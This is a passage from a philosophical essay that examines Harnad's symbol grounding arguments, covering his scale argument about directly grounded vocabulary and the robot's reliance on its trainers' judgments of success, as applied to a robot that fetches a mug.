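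Harnad's two tests from 1990 don't depend on the order in which a system acquired its abilities either. He can fairly say that a robot built this way is a poor model of how children learn, and he does say that such a hybrid could only be a useful tool, not a model of human thinking. That is an objection to using the robot to explain people, but it doesn't show that the robot's symbols need an outside interpreter.

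Harnad has a better argument about scale. He takes from dictionary studies a minimum of about a thousand words that must be connected directly to what they refer to, but he expects that people need far more. He thinks connecting a camera to a thousand objects would produce only a toy, because a grounded learner must be able to deal with all the things its words refer to. A robot that can handle mugs, sinks and towels has started to ground a small part of its vocabulary, but for most of its words it still has only what people have written.

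People also recorded movements for the robot to learn from, described the tasks and decided which results were right. None of them has to be in the kitchen when it picks up the mug, so they no longer supply the link between the word and the object. But the robot still goes by what its trainers counted as success. If it brings a bowl instead, the mistake matters to the person who wanted the mug. A thirsty child who reaches for her mug and gets an empty bowl has her own reason to try again.
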